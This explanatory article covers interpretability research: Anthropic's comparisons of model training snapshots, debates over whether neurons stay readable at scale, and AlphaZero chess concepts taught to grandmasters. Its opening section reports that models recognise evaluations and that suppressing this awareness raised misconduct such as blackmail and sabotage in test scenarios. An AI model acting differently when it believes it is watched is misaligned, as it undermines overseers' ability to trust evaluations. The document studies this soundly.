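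### What laboratories compare before a release

Anthropic has published several comparisons of this kind, mostly between stages of one model's training. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that its reconstruction error stayed about the same on other snapshots, then applied it to an early snapshot and to the final model. They ranked its features by how much their average activation had changed between the two.

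On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the ten entries that rose most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. People had written the labels for these entries to replace automated ones. The researchers then weakened these and other directions related to the model's awareness of being tested. In one set of 100 scenarios, weakening some of the directions raised the rate of misconduct from zero to as much as 8 or 9%. Weakening ten random entries had no such effect.

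Anthropic suspected that the model could already recognise tests early in post-training and that this recognition had become more prominent. That would be a change in how the model used an existing concept, which the method is well suited to finding. But the ranking would probably leave out a concept that first emerged after the snapshot used to train the dictionary.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic again inspected the ten entries that rose most on each test and published some of the more notable and interpretable. An entry for storytelling prose had risen on tests of blackmail and research sabotage. Anthropic suggested the model might increasingly be treating these scenarios as fiction, but said the significance was unclear.

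A separate check of chosen entries found one that rose sharply early in post-training and made the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely. It was active on formatting marks, seemingly random parts of images and some of the words in "I'm Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic." The words it promotes suggest a concept, but the inputs that activate it don't fit any obvious description. It could be a blend of unrelated features or a single feature that nobody knows how to describe yet.

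To compare Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4, Anthropic used the models' outputs instead of their features. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every candidate a score. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the two models' scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

If Sonnet 4 gives a word a score of 2 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, then with α = 1 the amplified score is 4. The amplified model pointed out more often that it was being tested and was blunter with users who got facts wrong.

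The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, likewise compares the model with Sonnet 4.6 on behaviours such as flattery and false statements. It also reports that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable in the new model's internal representations. Comparisons of behaviour can show that a new model acts differently from the last one, but not whether it does so because it has a new concept or because it uses an old one more.

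## Whether neurons stay readable as networks grow

Researchers add dictionaries, stitches and crosscoders to the model under study because they had come to believe that they could not read its neurons directly. In October 2026 a researcher who had helped to establish that view withdrew it and argued that people can read most neurons in today's large models. If that is right, it would be easier to see which concepts a network gains as it grows, but the labels might still miss some. An older prediction is that readability rises for a while as networks grow, before their concepts become alien.

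### A curve that falls, rises and falls again

In 2019 Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. That year, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* how Olah expected readability to change as models get stronger.

| Strength of the model | Readability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as linear regression | High | Each number has a plain meaning |
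| Weak neural network | Low | It has too little capacity for full concepts and relies on confused ones |
| Stronger, up to about human level | Rising | It has the capacity for crisp concepts that people share |
| Beyond human level | Falling | Its concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien |

A weak image network might, for instance, represent "brown fur on grass" because it cannot represent "dog". Olah's evidence for the rise in readability was that InceptionV1 was easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. The final fall would differ from the early one because concepts beyond human level would be clear but people would not have them, which is the model-to-human gap.

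In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah called the account pretty accurate. Asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, he speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could learn them with effort, and expected readability to decline because the concepts would take more and more work to learn, though they would be very useful once learned. Hubinger thought readability might keep rising if people had AI systems to help them read the networks.

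Daniel Filan objected in the same comments that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People understand one another's concepts well, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from a brain's wiring.

If Olah is right, neurons are easiest to read just before alien concepts start to become common, so success in reading neurons today is weak evidence that we will be able to read them in much stronger models.

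An early test found that neurons were no easier to read in larger models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, the smallest being GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). For each neuron, crowd workers saw images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every model, against 50% by guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved the scores, and the newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet, though most differences between models were not statistically significant. Scores dropped sharply when the two new images differed less in how strongly they activated the neuron.

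### Rereading an old image network

Nick Cammarata worked with Olah at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and others misread the evidence that had turned the field away from neurons.

The most famous piece of that evidence was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, 高 (2026) adds that fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round things push its activation below zero. Researchers had misinterpreted the neuron partly because they studied synthetic images, which a program adjusts until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The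 network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed hopeless, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak tools. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of size and found them broadly readable throughout. A neuron that covers many kinds of car in a small version is replaced in a large one by separate neurons for particular kinds, much as entries split in a larger dictionary.

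He also looked for the point at which a layer would have so few neurons that single neurons began to respond to unrelated things. According to the Leiphone report, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable but broader than before, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

On this account, a vocabulary from a small network would be true of a large one but too coarse. The finer neurons would need labels that the old list lacks, which would be a gap between the models, but people already have words for kinds of car. The network was also trained to sort photographs into categories that people had chosen, so even the largest version was under little pressure to develop alien concepts. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the rising part of Olah's curve but almost none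 about the final fall.

Even the rise in readability is still disputed. The Leiphone report lists ConvNeXt among the modern designs with over 99% readable neurons in the last layer, but ConvNeXt scored below GoogLeNet in 2023. The tests were different. Zimmermann and colleagues drew neurons from many layers and asked crowd workers to predict activations, whereas Cammarata's 99% figure is for the last layer and relies on researchers' judgement of what counts as readable. It would be a fairer comparison if crowd workers used his descriptions to predict new activations.

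### From under 2% to about 90%

For language models, the figures have changed even more. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The share fell to about 0.3% with a stricter cut-off of 0.8, so the choice of cut-off alone changed it fivefold.

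Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit treats each sign as a separate "pole" that can have its own function.

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2 to 4% |

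He says that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results, and leaves the details to a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). That paper's main results come from a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. The claim about trillions of parameters therefore has much less published evidence behind it than the audit of Qwen3-32B.

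Models, tools and definitions all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the jump from under 2% to about 90% doesn't show that stronger models are more readable. Cammarata warns against putting much weight on a single score. One of his examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The numbers below are invented to show how a threshold affects such a neuron.

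| Subject of the passage | Activation | Number of passages |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 8 to 10 | 50 |
| Other voyages | 3 to 5 | 200 |
| Steam engines | 1 to 2 | 750 |

Raters who look only at activations above half the maximum see 50 passages about the *Titanic* and record one job for the neuron. Those who look at the top quarter of active passages see 250, and 200 of them are about other voyages. If raters look at every active passage, only 5% are about the *Titanic*, and they could record three jobs, or one loose job such as "the age of steamships".

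Tools also affect the count. An automated check of the *Titanic* neuron reported unrelated functions, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each word.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a similar problem with labels based only on what activates a neuron. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if only its inputs are considered, although its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An existing automated label didn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute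 to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

### More neurons to read for every word

Independent evidence supports working with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's computation through neurons gives explanations as sparse as tracing it through the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

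Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons matter at a time. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others, though they accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

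inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share shrank.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
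|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Each neuron could stay as readable as before while a full explanation of one prediction became much longer and left more neurons unexplained. If 3% of the needed neurons were not understood at every model size, that would be about 420 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 8,600 in the largest.

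### Labels that go out of date

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by a pattern he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond also to inputs related to its original one, and then to inputs related to those. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things, but "diy" connects them.

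A person could easily describe this neuron at each stage, but a label written at the start would not stay true. The label "contains the letters iy" is correct at first. Once "diy" is the main input, the label is still correct but too broad, and for "do it yourself" it is false. An ordinary test might not catch the error. Suppose one in five of the passages that activate the neuron say "do it yourself" and the rest contain "iy". In a detection test with ten activating passages and ten random ones, the old label would classify about 18 of the 20 correctly.

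A neuron tends to respond to more things as training continues, so an early label such as "car" can become too narrow. In a larger network, several neurons tend to divide the work that one neuron did in a smaller network, so the smaller network's label is too broad for any of them. Separately trained networks also don't share neurons, so anyone reusing a label first has to decide which neuron in the new network it applies to.

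Labels may last longer once the main phase of training is over. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that finetuning, a shorter round of extra training, reuses neurons' existing functions. They studied models deliberately given backdoors and other unwanted behaviour, so ordinary finetuning could differ.

Growth of this kind could also hide a new concept. A neuron in a stronger model might start out responding to a familiar concept, then also come to respond to a related one that no one can name. Its label would still describe what it mainly responds to, so an audit would count it among the 90%.

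### What a fully labelled network could leave out

A plausible description is weak evidence by itself. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several standard methods produce convincing explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to an experiment in which a brain scanner and the usual statistics seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

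Tigges and colleagues partly do this by using their descriptions to make predictions. Given only a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results rule out descriptions that only sound good, but an incomplete description can pass both tests. If a neuron detects primes, the label "odd numbers below 20" would pass the first test, and someone following that label could write "3, 5, 7" and get a strong response.

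A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how a neuron might look to someone who lacks the concept it tracks. In the example, the neuron tracks entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system. Someone who has never heard of entropy notices that the neuron is more active when things are warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it tracks temperature plus something unrelated. In Cammarata's audit, such a neuron could count as having two related jobs, or one main job with an offshoot. Missing concepts may therefore also lie outside the unexplained 2 to 4%.

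The cat-and-car neuron is a real case of this mistake, even though what its examples share is a V shape, which everyone knows. For years researchers had a description that matched what they saw but missed what the examples had in common. They eventually found it, which is encouraging. If the examples shared a concept nobody has, better images would show them more clearly, but someone would still have to work out what unites them.

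Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2 to 4% is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Many of these may do little, or may have ordinary functions that the tools missed, as with "boat". Nothing in the audit suggests that they represent alien concepts. But if one in a thousand did, or about 65 to 130 poles, the overall figures would look the same.

A network can also use a concept that no single neuron represents. Suppose one neuron is active on odd numbers, another on numbers that are not multiples of 3, and a third on numbers that are not multiples of 5. Between 10 and 48, all three are active together only on primes. An auditor who had never heard of primes could label every neuron correctly, score the network as 100% readable, and miss that later layers respond to the combination. Qwen3-32B has more than a trillion pairs of neurons, so nobody could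 check them all by hand.

Some concepts in real models are spread over several neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) looked for groups of neurons that are active together in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The groups matched concepts that people recognise, and they steered the models better than sparse autoencoder entries did. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. They see this as good news because people can still interpret the individual neurons. Interpreting them helps most when the reader already knows the fact and can see why the neurons belong together.

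The audits also cover only the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that these neurons probably don't pack in extra features, but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but features would still be mixed together in the residual stream, where many dictionaries and probes take their activations.

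Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a short label for each neuron doesn't explain how millions of neurons work together. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

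The result will depend on which texts the testers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on unusual material, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. Advanced problems would also be worth adding. A neuron that matters mainly in research mathematics may respond weakly to a few things in ordinary text, and an audit that used only ordinary text would label the neuron as representing those things.

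## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters who learned them

In 2019 Olah speculated that the Go program AlphaGo Zero had abstractions that human players lacked, and that people could learn them with effort. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) is the most direct test so far of this model-to-human gap, in chess rather than Go. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, for concepts that don't appear in human games, and taught some of them to four grandmasters.

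Chess suits such a test well because people have recorded their chess knowledge for centuries, ratings measure skill fairly precisely, and programs have long been stronger than any person. AlphaZero also learned only by playing against itself, so if its concepts resemble ours, it didn't get them by imitating human games.

### What people know and what the machine knows

Schut and colleagues use H for the set of concepts and abilities that people have and M for the machine's set, the same notation that Hewitt and colleagues use. The two sets overlap in M ∩ H, while H − M contains what only people have and M − H contains what only the machine has.

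AlphaZero's chess concepts overlap heavily with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although nothing in its training had rewarded human-like play. This is some of the better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the usual explanation for shared concepts, that models learn them from human data, doesn't apply. But the rules of chess may push any strong player towards the same ideas.

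Schut and colleagues set aside the possibility that AlphaZero's strength comes from computing power alone, as a pocket calculator's does. They use "superhuman knowledge" to mean both new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge and knowledge that people don't have. Their M − H therefore includes unfamiliar uses of familiar ideas as well as concepts that people lack entirely.

### Finding a concept from good and bad continuations

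AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search uses these suggestions to explore many continuations and chooses the best one it finds, so every choice leaves a set of rejected alternatives.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that must help with some task and should contain nothing irrelevant. They assume each concept is a direction v in the activations at one layer, and they look for concepts that explain a series of moves (a plan) rather than a single position.

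To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 rating points apart, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker.

They then compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with a worse one from the same search. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen continuation and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of the worse one, the task is to

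make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, with v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. The condition requires the concept to be more present in the good line than in the bad one after every move. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁ under these conditions is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably because any solution better than all those near it is also the best overall. The researchers dropped pairs of continuations that the search had rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between them might have been arbitrary.

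The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on the same side of the board, and a grandmaster in the study chose that move too. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row and starting to regroup White's pieces on the other side. This eases the pressure on the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

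Suppose, with invented numbers, that each activation in this position has three numbers, and that the search also considered a line starting with Rxh5.

| Position | Line starting with Qc1 | Line starting with Rxh5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, −1) |
| After two moves | (5, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

A v made entirely of zeros would satisfy the condition as stated, so assume that the good line has to lead by at least 2 each time. Both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) achieve this, and the method returns (1, 0, 0) because its sum is smaller, 1 rather than 3. It therefore gives no weight to the second and third numbers, each of which favours Qc1 after one of the moves and Rxh5 after the other.

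A real activation at one of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers, so a vast number of vectors would fit a single pair of lines. To narrow the choice, Schut and colleagues added worse continuations that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. Each one adds conditions, making v less likely to mix unrelated things.

This procedure uses no human labels. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a page on the forum LessWrong, connects the work to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and cites an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that such methods should keep working on superhuman systems. Working without labels is easier in chess than it would be elsewhere, because the rules settle who has won and the search produces a ranked list of worse alternatives for every move. An AI that runs a vault has no comparable source of answers about whether the diamond is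 safe.

### Keeping what a weaker network can learn

The method produces many vectors, and a lot of them represent known ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a vector only if it was teachable, which they tested on an earlier version of AlphaZero:

1. Find prototypes of the concept, which are positions where the same v separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one.
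2. Pick as the student the latest saved version of the network that agrees with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of these positions.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes, so that the probabilities it gives to moves come closer to those of the final network.
4. Count how often the two agree on prototypes that the student has not seen.

Other students, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved more slowly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level of agreement with the final network on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play.

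Students trained on a concept's prototypes outperformed students trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. The prototypes were evidently good teaching material in general, so a student's score can rise partly for reasons other than learning that one concept.

This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. It is also a small experiment on the gap between weaker and stronger models, because it finds positions where a weaker network usually disagrees with a stronger one and shows that examples can close much of the difference. The student was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same design and from the same training run. Human players differ from the teacher much more, so this step may have kept concepts that are too hard for people and removed some that they could have learned.

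### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

A concept that an early version of AlphaZero lacked may be one that people have known for centuries, so Schut and colleagues also filtered for novelty to humans. They fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and measured the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions along which they vary. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The ranks of the raw board positions were nearly equal (728 and 730), so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference. They looked for new concepts in these two layers.

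They then tested each vector separately. From each set of activations they computed a list of basis vectors, the building blocks from which the activations can be put together, and tried to rebuild v from the first k vectors on each list:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

Each error is the smallest possible squared distance between v and a weighted sum of the k basis vectors. A positive score means that the basis vectors from AlphaZero's games can approximate v more closely than those from human games. To pass, a vector needed a positive score for every k tested.

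Suppose each game is represented by three numbers, and that human games vary only in the first two while AlphaZero's vary only in the first and third.

| Concept vector | Error using human games | Error using AlphaZero's games | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejected |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | Rejected |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | Kept |

The filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those were also novel by this measure.

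That measure is fairly lenient. It sets no minimum margin, so a vector can pass by being very slightly easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from those games whether or not the idea is new to people.

A deeper problem is that the study uses human games as a proxy for everything people know about chess. If a grandmaster considers a quiet queen retreat and rejects it, the game doesn't record the idea. Schut and colleagues also mention that people play to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero was trained to find the best move. Some of what looks like missing knowledge in human games could therefore be a sensible choice of a simpler plan.

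### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

All four players in the human study hold or have held world championship titles, and they rank in the top 0.004% of players worldwide. Each worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, so the study covered 13 concepts in all. It had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept and wrote down their thinking.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
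3. The player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers never told the players what a concept was or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 47% |
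| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25% to 47% |

Every player improved, and the one with the lowest initial score improved most. (The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be right for a final score of 7 out of 16. With 7 out of 15, the gain is 9 points.) Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

On the puzzles for one concept, a grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster had moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then brings it back to e3. The pawn move weakens the black king's position, which makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and then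 goes on developing pieces. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a modest queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later offers the b-pawn, directly in front of White's king, to open up the position. The grandmaster who missed this idea explained afterwards what the queen move achieved and called the pawn push "not natural". In other comments, players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new". One player who had seen the solutions still called one of them a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

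### How much the players learned

The rise from 25% to 47% is large, but the study has only four participants, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose eight times, stayed the same three times and fell twice, for a total of 11 extra puzzles, and the smallest standard error consistent with those results is about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than two and a half times that error. If only the direction of each change counts, the evidence is weaker, since ten coin tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time.

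The players may have learned the concepts, or they may have learned only to look for strange, quiet moves after seeing AlphaZero's answers to a dozen puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the second possibility priming. They can't say how much it contributed, though they argue that elite players search for unobvious ideas anyway. The human study had no comparison group, unlike the experiment with networks, which included a group trained on random positions. A fairer test would show some players AlphaZero's answers to equally difficult puzzles on other concepts. If their scores rose as much, the gain would have little to do with the particular concepts.

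A player can also find the right move for the wrong reason. According to the preprint, Schut and colleagues counted such answers as incorrect when the player's comments revealed the mistake. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on how much each player wrote and how well the researchers understood the concept. They acknowledge that it may not be clear what the bishop and queen puzzles have in common. They describe the concept behind Qc1 only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding, but that it is hard to judge how complete it was.

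To relate the new concepts to familiar ones, the researchers built a graph of how concept vectors influence one another. The concept behind the bishop and queen puzzles was linked to "space", the amount of the board a side controls, and to "recapture". These links help place the concept but don't define it. It behaves much like a dictionary entry that responds consistently to something nobody can name. The grandmasters made progress on it without a name for it.

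The concepts seem to be new combinations of familiar ideas rather than alien ones. Players have long known how to provoke a pawn weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but were surprised that the first could prepare the second. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have strong habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A dictionary of a weaker program's concepts might contain every idea in such a plan without showing how they combine.

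The filters may also make AlphaZero's concepts as a whole look easier to learn than they are. Every concept shown to the players had already proved learnable from a few examples, and the study would have discarded any concept that no weaker network could learn that way. We therefore can't infer from the result what share of M − H people could learn.

Schut and colleagues also chose experts at the edge of human knowledge, because the new ideas might lie within these players' "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. This fits the concern about large jumps in capability, since the concepts of a program far ahead of the best players may lie outside that zone.

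Teaching is also slow. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen, Claude could not interpret 1,845 entries. At three or four concepts per expert, studying them all would take roughly 460 to 615 experts. Most of the entries are probably not worth studying, but nobody knows in advance which ones are.

### Where human concepts fade inside a chess network

Schut and colleagues searched late layers for concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked instead for the point in a network where human concepts stop being readable. Their network has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and plays at grandmaster level without search.

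They chose six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), and trained probes to distinguish positions with a concept from positions without it. In layers 2 to 5, their best method was about 80 to 85% accurate for the clearer concepts. By layer 15, accuracy for most concepts had fallen to between 50 and 65%, not far above guessing. Accuracy declined with all three of their probing methods.

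Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. Chess experts labelled 240 positions for the test. A probe for knight outposts trained on ordinary chess fell from 84% to 72%, and one for centre control from 77% to 73%. They describe the overall drop as 10 to 20%, though the individual results they list fall by 1 to 12 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract principles. The network also plays much worse on Chess960, so it isn't a strong player using alien concepts there.

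Lomasov and colleagues interpret the fading of human concepts in later layers as a drift towards alien representations, and write that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But the layers are stages in one calculation, so comparing them doesn't compare a weaker player with a stronger one. By layer 15 the network may have already used the fact that a knight has an outpost and no longer need to store it. Low accuracy shows that a human concept is hard to read at that layer, but doesn't show what has replaced it.

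Comparing networks of different strengths at matching stages would better test whether stronger networks rely less on human concepts. Researchers could also search for novel concepts in this network's late layers, where the human ones fade. Finding teachable concepts there would make the case for a real drift away from human concepts much stronger.

### Proofs and experiments that people struggle to follow

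Mathematicians have met a related problem with an AI system's proof. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* (Landymore, 2026) reported in September that they were still unpacking OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, because the proof was nearly incomprehensible. This is evidence about the system's output, not the concepts inside the model, since a proof can be hard to read because it is long or badly organised, even if every idea in it is familiar. Any beginner can read the chess move Qc1, but even grandmasters find the reason for it hard to see.

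Physicists have similar worries. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen professor who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's account of an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* in MIT Technology Review. Krenn finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. An AI-designed gravitational-wave detector may already be an example. It improves on existing designs although nobody understands why it works, according to *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum.

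Krenn doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and hopes that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into manageable pieces. Some of Krenn's work supports that hope. Krenn and Champion (2026) describe Theseus, an algorithm that designs quantum-optics experiments and presents them as simplified graphs. One design produced entanglement, a quantum link between particles, for two-level quantum systems called qubits. The researchers immediately saw from the graph why the design worked and extended the idea to systems with more levels. But Krenn's team built Theseus so that people could reuse its solutions, whereas AlphaZero's training rewarded only good play.

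## Finding missing concepts and giving them new words

Schut and colleagues found new concepts in AlphaZero by comparing moves that its search had ranked. Most models don't produce such a ranking, so researchers need another sign that their vocabulary lacks a concept. Once they find a missing concept, they also need a way to refer to it.

### When familiar concepts contradict each other

One possible sign of a missing concept is that known concepts relate to each other in a way that makes no sense. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver can get closer to both poles at once by going deeper. The two distances seem to contradict each other because the person has no concept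 of depth. In the paper, a hidden concept that causes such a contradiction is called "frustrating", a term from the physics of magnets.

In an invented example, a teacher wants to predict which pupils will pass an exam using three known concepts, their hours of maths study, language study and television. The teacher assumes that every evening has the same number of free hours, so more of one activity means less of the others. The hidden concept is effort. Pupils who make more effort study both subjects more and watch less television.

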